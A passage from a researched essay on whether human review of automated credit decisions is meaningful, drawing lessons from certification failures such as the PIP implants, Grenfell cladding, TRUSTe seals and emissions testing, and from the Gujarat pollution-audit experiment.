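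The court closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The scoring therefore still falls under Article 22 even if a loan officer clicks "refuse" after each poor score.

It is unclear what counts as "strongly". The override rate may not help much, because a court that looked only at that rate would treat the careful and hurried officers from the earlier example alike. The ruling is also less clearly relevant to a lender that runs its own scoring system, because no information gets lost between two companies.

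Britain has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. The Act also allows most significant automated decisions as long as the company tells people about them and lets them give their views, get human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

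This combination probably weakens the incentive for humanwashing. A British lender that uses no sensitive data can openly automate its refusals, so pretending that an officer decided saves it only the cost of the safeguards. But more people may get decisions that no human looked at.

### Does human oversight protect bad systems?

Ben Green goes further than critics who say that reviewers miss errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they make matters worse. As Wilson and colleagues quote him, such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" and let agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm. In his view, agencies adopt systems they should have rejected, and the reviewer takes the blame.

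Some evidence supports the claim about blame. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. American safety investigators had named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but had also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for an accident as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

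Involving a human can also create liability. Patients could keep suing Cigna over its 1.2-second reviews partly because its own rules required a doctor's evaluation. If the rules had allowed an algorithm to decide, the patients would not have had that argument.

The claim that oversight rules encourage organisations to adopt bad systems is harder to assess. Green read policies and research on how people use algorithms. He didn't compare agencies that had oversight rules with similar agencies that had none, which is roughly the comparison needed to show that the rules changed what agencies adopted. The claim fits Article 22 quite well, since adding a person there removes restrictions. It fits the AI Act less well, because a loan-screening system with a human reviewer is still high-risk and must meet the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and risk management.

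Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then get a say on whether to adopt the algorithm. This proposal makes sense even if he is wrong about legitimisation, because good evidence that reviewers miss most errors is reason enough to ask for a test first.

### The case for procedures

Small companies would struggle without standards, because a provider with ten employees can't pay lawyers to debate the meaning of "effective". EVS argues that harmonised standards turn the law into usable engineering practice. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for checklists. They worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into requirements and questions for the provider of a hiring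 system.

Their checklist also shows the limits of following steps. The hiring system relies on another company's language model, so the system's provider may be unable to get the technical information needed to answer some of the questions. Users may then struggle to oversee the system. Leaving those answers blank would let buyers see what is unknown, but a vendor that wants to make a sale has a reason to fill them in anyway.

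Companies' habit of copying one another could even help. If the final oversight standard requires tests on real reviewers, companies that only want to look respectable will copy the tests, and some will learn what share of errors their reviewers catch, even if they never meant to find out.

Organizations can also start to follow procedures they adopted for show. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that officially adopted a formal budgeting method but kept budgeting the old way. To keep up appearances, it hired people who believed in the method, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it. This is a single case, and it depended on the believers gaining power. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006), a study of 708 American workplaces, similarly found that making particular people or committees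 responsible for diversity increased the number of women and Black people in management more than diversity training did. For the lender, a head of oversight who can slow down the loan queue would probably improve oversight more than another course on automation bias.

Records also make later enforcement possible, even if a company keeps them for show. ProPublica got its 1.2-second figure from Cigna's own documents. Bauer points out that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume in some cases that a product was defective. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers harm such as injury and property damage, so it would help a patient more than someone refused a loan.

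But a lender that expects to hand over its records will think about which ones to create. A claimant's lawyer would struggle to use a log of 10,000 approvals against it, but would ask first for any seeded-error test showing that its officers catch 20% of errors.

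## How have certificates for other safety rules failed?

A lender can still get a certificate if it does badly on a seeded-error test and withholds the result from its auditor. A maker of building panels did something very similar with a fire test, and its panels later burned on Grenfell Tower in London. Withholding evidence is one of four ways a certificate can mislead the people who rely on it.

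| What goes wrong | How it could happen with AI oversight | Where it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant lies to the certifier | A vendor hides a test in which its reviewers missed most errors | Breast implants; Grenfell Tower |
| The certifier is lenient | An auditor accepts ten-second reviews to keep a client | Grenfell Tower; privacy seals; vehicle emissions tests; probably credit ratings |
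| Weak applicants seek the badge | Vendors that buyers distrust are the keenest to get a certificate | Privacy seals |
| The badge covers less than buyers believe | A certificate covers written procedures, and buyers assume it covers the catch rate | Breast implants; Grenfell Tower; privacy seals |

### Breast implants with a CE mark

A company needed a CE mark to sell breast implants in the EU. To get one under the medical devices directive then in force, the manufacturer hired a notified body, a firm that a government has authorised to assess products. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland, and obtained the mark. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP's implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews.

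PIP had filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the approved medical gel. A court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. TÜV, the German certifier, called the fraud "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress' *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018). Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018) reported that the final ruling in the criminal case recognised TÜV as a victim.

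TÜV also argued in its defence that its job was only to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). Few patients would have understood this from a CE mark.

French civil courts spent more than a decade considering what TÜV should have noticed. In 2013, a court in Toulon found it liable and awarded about $3,300 to each of some 1,700 women, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015. The EU's Court of Justice then ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). But if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, a notified body had to take all the steps necessary to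 investigate. The court did not decide whether TÜV was liable.

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, applied this test in 2018. TÜV's side had stated that it checked PIP's raw material records, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). The court ruled that TÜV should have investigated further, and might then have learned that PIP bought an amount of approved gel that didn't match the number of implants it sold.

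In February 2021, an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence called this discrepancy "obvious". It ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case involving more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that other appeals courts reached very different decisions that year. In January and June 2024, the Cour de cassation held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made inspections, either unannounced or prompted by the circumstances, that could have revealed the defect, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025).

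The implant maker PIP lied to its certifier, TÜV, but TÜV could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its implant sales without a laboratory. An auditor of human oversight could make a similar comparison. If a lender claims that its officers spent five minutes on each of 10,000 applications, they must have worked about 833 hours, and payroll records showing 170 hours would disprove the claim. Records that matched the claim would still not show what share of errors the officers caught.

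### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, examines how manufacturers tested, certified and sold the materials on the tower's outer walls.

English building regulations required those walls to resist the spread of fire adequately. Under official guidance for buildings over 18 metres, cladding panels needed a surface rated "Class 0" or European Class B, and insulation had to be of "limited combustibility", or the builder could show that the complete wall system had met the criteria in a large-scale fire test. The law didn't require a certificate for each product, but having one made it easier to satisfy designers and building inspectors. The inquiry calls certificates a "powerful marketing tool". The British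 Board of Agrément (BBA), which certified the panels, was a commercial organisation whose customers were manufacturers.

Arconic made the panels from two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a flammable plastic. Builders could rivet the panels flat or hang them on rails as folded trays called cassettes. In 2004, a French laboratory tested both versions for Arconic. The riveted panel achieved Class B, but the laboratory stopped the cassette test early because the panel was giving off too much heat. Arconic sent the BBA the riveted result and withheld the cassette result, although its contract required it to disclose any test data. In 2008, the BBA issued a certificate that covered both versions without distinguishing between them.

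In February 2014, after further tests, Arconic told its sales staff that panels of this type were now Class E, on a European scale from A1 down to F. Less than three months later, its UK sales representative sent the old certificate, without comment, to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower. The contractor later used cassettes. Arconic argued that designers were responsible for ensuring that a product suited their building. The inquiry partly agreed, but said designers could do this only if they had the information, which Arconic had withheld.

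The BBA made this deception easy. Nobody there had expertise in how materials react to fire, and the BBA let Arconic propose wording for the certificate. During a review that began in 2013, BBA staff wrote to Arconic at least 12 times asking for updated information and got no useful answer. In January 2015, they decided to complete the review using Arconic's website, datasheets and brochures, which contained the kind of claims the BBA was supposed to check. At the time, the BBA did not normally suspend a certificate when a company ignored its questions.

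The BBA was even more accommodating to Kingspan, which made an insulation board called K15. The BBA's first certificate for K15 included a Class 0 rating, although the BBA had obtained no test data. In the same certificate, it advised designers to consult Kingspan before using K15 on tall buildings, which effectively let the manufacturer approve its own product.

Another certifier, Local Authority Building Control (LABC), represents councils' building inspectors. It told manufacturers that its certificates could be a "fast track" past those inspectors. Celotex wanted a certificate for RS5000, the main insulation later used on the tower. A wall containing RS5000 had passed the large-scale fire test, but it also contained magnesium oxide boards that the test report didn't mention. Even without those boards, a pass would have covered only walls built the same way. LABC's assessor nevertheless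 used Celotex's own wording to draft an approval for tall buildings, before seeing the report that classified the test result.

Other inspectors then relied on the certificates, even when they had reason to doubt them. NHBC, which inspects many new homes, knew by late 2013 that K15 didn't qualify as a material of limited combustibility, but kept accepting it on tall buildings. An NHBC witness told the inquiry that the organisation had questioned the point of rejecting K15 when council inspectors would probably approve it.

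The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses the UK's certification bodies and gets most of its money from their fees. It was supposed to review each of the BBA's product schemes at least once every four years, but it reviewed the one for walls and cladding only once between 2008 and 2016. After the fire, UKAS assessors examined the panels' certificate and reported that appropriate test data supported it. They didn't notice that the data covered only riveted panels.

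The inquiry traces the BBA's failures to a conflict between attracting customers and investigating them rigorously. It acknowledges that manufacturers deceived the BBA, but concludes that robust procedures would have made this impossible. That seems too optimistic, because determined liars can also forge test results. But Arconic didn't forge anything here, and its omission would have been much harder to sustain if the BBA had asked directly about cassettes or threatened to suspend the certificate.

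A certificate can also mislead when the manufacturer isn't trying to deceive anyone. Siderise made the tower's cavity barriers, strips that close the gap behind the cladding to slow a fire. A laboratory had tested them between concrete lintels, but on the tower they had to seal against panels that could warp or fall off. The laboratory warned that its results might not apply to other constructions, and Siderise left the warning out of its datasheet. The inquiry found no evidence that Siderise intended to mislead.

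Buyers of human oversight could easily make the same mistake. A vendor might report, truthfully, that its reviewers caught 70% of planted errors when they checked 20 cases a day. If the lender gives its officers 300 cases a day, that result is weak evidence of how many errors they will catch. Anthropic's testers, for example, did much worse late in a session than at the start. A certificate for an oversight product would therefore have to specify the workload, much as the BBA's certificate should have specified the fixing method.

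### Privacy seals and the websites that wanted them

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, which had to meet its standards for handling personal data. Some seals also covered outside rules, such as an American law on children's privacy and the Safe Harbor framework for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. Websites displayed the seals to reassure visitors. "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers," the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, said in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

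The economist Benjamin Edelman found, in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He judged more than 500,000 popular websites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked downloads for spyware and gave each site a new email address to see whether spam followed. His *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4% of the sites TRUSTe certified were untrustworthy. A significant difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites, so he wasn't just comparing online shops with hobby pages.

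Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, the same process that drives good cars out of the used-car market in Akerlof's model. A dubious website gains much more from a privacy seal than a famous bank does, because customers already trust the bank. If the certifier doesn't check applicants carefully, the seal attracts the sites that least deserve it.

The same could happen with certificates for AI oversight. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 vendors sell poor oversight, and that 40% of these and 20% of the good vendors apply for a certificate. The certifier then receives 80 poor applicants and 160 good ones. If it accepts them all, a third of certified vendors are poor, compared with about 16% of uncertified ones. Even if it rejected half of the poor applicants and none of the good ones, certified vendors would be no more likely to be good than uncertified ones.

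TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants, on average, failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This is a weak answer, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still approve most of the bad ones. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's standards concerned how sites used personal information, so a site could meet TRUSTe's standards and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. In that case, the seal covered less than visitors probably assumed, which is a different problem from careless checking. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

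Edelman found that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had some limited value. This suggests that careful screening can offset the tendency of weak applicants to seek a badge.

TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked certified companies every year, but according to the FTC, it skipped these checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also let websites describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe said that it had missed less than 10% of the checks, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. It settled the case in 2014 for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's final order (2015) forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

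### Competing on leniency

The BBA and TRUSTe might simply have been badly run, but competition can push even a well-run certifier towards leniency. Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. American financial rules long relied on ratings, for example to limit which debts money market funds could hold. A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate it, and a high rating helps it borrow more cheaply. Moody's and S&P historically dominated this business. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied how their ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, grew.

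The two older agencies' ratings became more generous. Investors normally demand a higher yield from a riskier bond, but the ratings matched bond yields less closely than before. They also became worse at predicting which issuers would default.

Fitch's growth may not have caused this. Fitch grew more in some industries than in others, and the link between its market share and higher ratings can disappear once an analysis controls for lasting differences between industries. Still, the result fits Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model, in which issuers shop for the most flattering rating. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a later study of credit ratings given to governments, suggests that a smaller agency, DBRS, was relatively lenient as it entered that market. But the study also found that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win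 business.

Patterson (2014), in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, argues that competition among credit-rating agencies failed only if its purpose was to produce accurate ratings. Issuers paid for the ratings and wanted high ones more than accurate ones, so on this view the market served its customers.

New York's vehicle emissions testing is an even clearer example. The state requires regular tests, which licensed private garages carry out. Drivers choose and pay the garage, and they need a pass to keep the car legally on the road. The state limits what garages can charge, so they can't easily compete on price, but they can attract customers by making the test easier to pass.

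In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The researchers couldn't assign competitors to garages at random, so unmeasured differences between neighbourhoods might explain part of the gap. But losing customers after failing their cars would push a garage to be lenient.

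Some car emissions inspectors retest a borderline car until it passes, while others test a cleaner car in its place or divert the exhaust away from the testing equipment, according to Pierce and Snyder in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*. They found that 27 American states gave emissions testing to competing private firms, while 11 ran the test stations themselves. In 2011, New York authorities arrested four inspectors and accused them of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for cars that nobody had tested (Automotive Fleet, 2011).

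*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing AI audits, cites evidence that garages with more opportunities to sell customers something else were more likely to pass cars that didn't meet the standard. An auditor of AI oversight that also sells training or consulting would have a similar reason to avoid upsetting a client. The paper also criticises an audit of Pymetrics, a company that makes hiring software, because Pymetrics helped frame its auditors' questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could turn into "rubber stamping" if auditors have to compete for contracts from the AI companies they evaluate.

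Drivers just want the certificate, so an easy emissions test doesn't deceive them. It harms the people who breathe the exhaust, who have no say in which garage a driver uses. A lender that needs an audit only to show a regulator is in much the same position, and its loan applicants bear the harm. Publishing each auditor's pass rate wouldn't make such a lender choose a stricter auditor, and might help it find a lenient one.

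### Famous failures and unnoticed ones

These cases show how certification can fail, but not how often. Investigators looked closely at TÜV and the BBA because the implants and the cladding had already hurt people. Certifiers rarely get that scrutiny without a disaster, and inspection schemes that make companies behave better rarely become famous. The Grenfell inquiry examined the BBA's certificates for two products and thought it likely that the BBA had mishandled its commercial conflict in other cases too. That inference is reasonable because the conflict affected all the BBA's work, but the inquiry didn't test it on a random sample of certificates.

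The studies of websites and cars are less vulnerable to this problem because they include ordinary cases. They also give a more favorable picture of certification. Only about 5% of the TRUSTe-certified sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, and TRUSTe said it carried out more than 90% of its annual checks. But most uncertified sites were fine too, and visitors would have done better to choose those. Showing that a certificate is useful therefore requires a higher success rate among certified companies than among similar companies without one.

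Looking only at famous cases can also make certification seem more reliable than it is, because some failures never come to light. A fire or a leaking implant eventually draws attention to a bad certificate, but wrongly refused loans usually don't. A certifier of human oversight could therefore be as lenient as the BBA for years without anyone noticing. To find out how often such certificates fail, someone would have to run seeded-error tests on officers at randomly chosen certified lenders, including those that have never had a complaint.

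## When has private inspection worked?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers checked pollution audits by remeasuring factories' pollution soon after the official auditors had visited and comparing the results. They also tested a different way of hiring and paying the auditors, which led them to report far more honestly.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audits in 1996, after farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Each year, heavily polluting plants had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict, because an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

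But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

The researchers worked with the board on an experiment covering all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

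- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, not from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

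Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked some plants audited under the old rules. The auditors had reported that about 16% of readings were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 44% were. Many auditors seem to have written down a number slightly below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

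Under the new rules, auditors reported about 33% of readings over the limit, and the re-checks found about 39%. Auditors falsely reported about 5% of readings as legal, down from 29% under the old rules. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so better auditors joining the experiment can't explain the result.

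About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the difference, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

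The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because of how the board punished violations. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time when the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when it exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate reports seem to have led plants to clean up only where they expected a serious penalty.

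The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with re-checks.

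### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees in January 2015, after the High Court approved them. J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment, reports in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that plants now pay a fixed fee and software picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff have any say in the choice.

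The state did not keep the on-site re-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which funded the study, reports that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to remeasure. Nobody at the board explained why. 3ie suggests that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors may have prevented it.

It is hard to tell whether the auditors have stayed honest without re-checks. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, examined 26 of Gujarat's audit reports from 2017 to 2019. It found air pollution figures that didn't match the board's own inspections, but it doesn't give the size or direction of the differences. The board didn't publish the audit reports, so the public couldn't check them.

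Other Indian states considered Gujarat's system, but by 2019 none had copied it. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment and allow the government to bar auditors who falsify data. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, so it isn't clear how widely random assignment will apply.

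### Who pays for factory inspections

Clothing, electronics and toy brands often hire private auditors to check their suppliers for problems such as child labor, blocked fire exits and illegal wages. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories don't distort the results. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

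| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | About one more violation |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
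| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

Teams with more experienced auditors also reported more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before.

Who paid the auditor mattered much less here than in Gujarat, where auditors under the old rules left out most violations. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had less power to reward a lenient auditor with more work.

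Nobody re-checked these factories, so the study can't show which audits were accurate. An auditor is more likely to overlook a blocked exit than to invent one, so more reported violations probably mean a better audit. But the comparison can't reveal problems that every team missed. In Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), an auditor described ignoring suspected problems because investigating them properly would take weeks, and said that "time is not part of this whole game." An audit can still be too short when the brand pays for it.

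A lender hiring someone to assess its human oversight can easily apply two of these findings. It can ask for different assessors each time and ask what training they have had in spotting careless review.

### A certificate that went with fewer injuries

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it required an organisation to have certain procedures but didn't set a level of performance.

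Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official American injury data. Certified workplaces were safer, partly because safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. Certification also reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, which the researchers estimated by matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing how their injury numbers changed.

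Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary factories have 10 injuries a year per 100 workers, and factories that later get certified already have 8. After certification, their rate falls to 6.4, while the rate at ordinary factories stays at 10. Certified factories now have 3.6 fewer injuries per 100 workers than ordinary ones, but certification caused only 1.6 of that difference. A company looking for a safe supplier can consider the full 3.6, but a government that wants to reduce injuries should count only the 1.6.

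This is the opposite of what happened with TRUSTe's privacy seals, which attracted worse websites. Perhaps setting up safety procedures is harder for a badly run factory than getting a seal is for a dubious website. The 20% figure could still be too high, because a factory might hire a safety-minded manager who both seeks the certificate and prevents accidents in other ways. Employers also supply the injury figures themselves. Research outside the United States is more mixed, with some studies showing no clear improvement.

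The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to *Prioritizing people*, a report by the certification company BSI. BSI presents the result as evidence that adopting "a management system standard" improves performance, but a study of one safety standard can't support such a broad claim. BSI also sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management, and a buyer could assume that the benefit carries over. It might, but a lender rarely learns that it wrongly refused a loan, whereas a factory manager hears about a crushed hand the same day and can change the procedure that caused it.

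### Kosher food and electrical goods

Kosher certification has earned lasting trust in the United States even though food companies choose and pay their certifiers. Buyers can't taste whether food meets the requirements of Jewish dietary law, so kosher food is a credence good. In *Kosher* (2013), the law professor Timothy Lytton describes how unreliable certification was in the early twentieth century, when fraud was common in New York's meat trade and businesses often directly paid the rabbis who supervised them. The large agencies that came to dominate the market, such as the Orthodox Union, put inspectors on their own payroll, so factories now pay the agency rather than the person checking their ingredients.

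Lytton attributes much of the improvement to certifiers' dependence on one another. A biscuit approved by one agency may contain a flavoring approved by another, and if the flavoring isn't kosher, neither is the biscuit, so agencies have good reason to watch each other's standards. If one becomes careless, the others can refuse ingredients it has approved, which makes it harder for its clients to sell to other kosher manufacturers.

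A committed minority of observant Jews also read labels closely and report anything suspicious, and the agencies publish alerts about mislabeled products. Many inspectors share these customers' beliefs and would want the food to be kosher even if nobody could catch a mistake. Lytton's book draws on history and interviews, not tests of randomly chosen products, so it is better evidence of why people trust the system than of how often errors occur.

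Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had a different reason to be strict. It began in Chicago in 1894, when fire insurers backed an engineer, William Merrill, to test electrical equipment. Manufacturers paid for the tests, which could have encouraged leniency, but the insurers had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building, so they lost money if the tests were too easy. UL also inspected factories without warning to check that the goods on sale still matched the sample that had passed.

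UL's tests were not foolproof. In 1980, Federal Pacific Electric's parent company disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained UL approval for its circuit breakers by deception. The insurers' role has since shrunk. UL's testing business is now a for-profit company and has traded on the New York Stock Exchange since 2024, so it relies more on its reputation than it did when it was backed by insurers who had to pay for fire damage.

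### Would the same conditions hold for AI oversight?

The successful cases share some features. Someone other than the inspected party picks or pays the inspector, someone rechecks the results, errors come to light, and the inspector suffers for them.

| | Someone else picks or pays | Results re-checked | Errors come to light | Inspector loses by them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Yes | Yes | Through re-checks | Yes, through lower pay |
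| Kosher certification | No | By other agencies | Sometimes, through buyers and other agencies | Yes, through lost clients |
| UL under the insurers | Partly | By factory visits | Often, through fires | Yes, through its backers' losses |
| AI oversight at a lender | Usually not | Rarely | Mostly not, for wrong refusals | Rarely |

Kosher certification suggests that an inspector can stay honest even when the client chooses and pays them, as long as other people are likely to discover mistakes and take their business elsewhere. If so, Gujarat's decision to drop the re-checks may matter more than its decision to have plants pay the fixed fee.

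Independent selection would be the easiest condition to copy. Software like Gujarat's could assign auditors to lenders at random. But the AI Act doesn't currently require an outside auditor for credit systems.

Re-checking is harder because a second loan officer who reads the same file may miss the same mistake, whereas Gujarat's engineers could put an instrument in the same chimney a week later. The inspector would also need many files. Suppose the AI gets 5% of applications wrong and the officers catch 70% of its errors. A re-check of 500 ordinary applications would contain only about 25 AI errors, so the measured catch rate could easily be from 52% to 88%. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 61% to 79%. Getting the same precision from ordinary applications would take about 2,000 files, and the inspector would have to recognise every error in them.

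Finding wrong refusals is the hardest part. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, but this takes years and some of the loans will go bad.

Watchful buyers are unlikely to help either. People who keep kosher eat the food they check, but a lender buys the oversight and the loan applicant suffers when it fails. An insurer that covered the lender's legal claims would have a reason to demand better review, but only to prevent mistakes that lead to claims. It would pay nothing for a wrong refusal that nobody challenged. An auditor that approved careless oversight would also lose nothing, unless someone ran a seeded-error test and cut its pay or revoked its licence because of the result.

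Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit to compare their readings with, but even an honest auditor of human oversight would not. So a lender whose officers caught 20% of planted errors could accept the auditor's figure and still argue that its oversight was "effective".

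## What has compliance software done to compliance?

The closest precedent for a loan officer checking an AI's recommendations is a bank analyst checking a computer's alerts about possible money laundering. Banks were buying software for this job before products sold to help firms meet regulatory duties became known as RegTech. Companies buy similar products to ask website visitors for consent to cookies and to prepare for security audits.

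Most RegTech follows the same steps. The vendor turns a legal rule into something a computer can check, such as "three cash deposits just under $10,000 in one week". The software collects the customer's data, compares it with the rule and flags anything that matches. Staff look at the flagged cases, and the software keeps a record and often drafts the report. Turning the legal rule into a computer check involves a legal judgement that the customer may never see, as Bamberger warned.

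The market for compliance software grew quickly after the 2008 financial crisis. American and European governments made banks report far more data about their trades and risks, and fines became much larger. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures that included leaving more than 17,000 alerts unreviewed. Banks hired thousands of compliance staff and bought software to limit how many more they would need. By 2015, the British government and its financial regulator were promoting RegTech as an industry of its own.

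### Sixteen million alerts

In the United States, banks send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) divides the work into six stages:

1. The bank runs a monitoring system.
2. Staff review each alert and dismiss the false ones.
3. They gather information on the rest and open cases.
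4. Someone decides whether each case is suspicious enough to report.
5. If it isn't, staff write down why.
6. If it is, they write and file the report.

Most alerts never get past the second stage. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, found that 19 American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 reports, or about 4 for every 100 alerts. The banks that also answered a question about cases filed reports on 42% of those they opened. At these rates, 1,000 alerts led to roughly 95 cases and 40 reports. At the typical bank that kept track, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports, which would be one or two of those 40.

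These ratios are approximate because the alerts concerned only money laundering, while the reports also covered fraud. They fit the industry estimate, repeated in *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026), that more than 95% of alerts are false positives. But an alert that an analyst dismissed isn't necessarily false. Banks rarely learn which dismissed transactions were criminal, so the figure doesn't measure the analysts' catch rate, just as an override rate doesn't measure a loan officer's.

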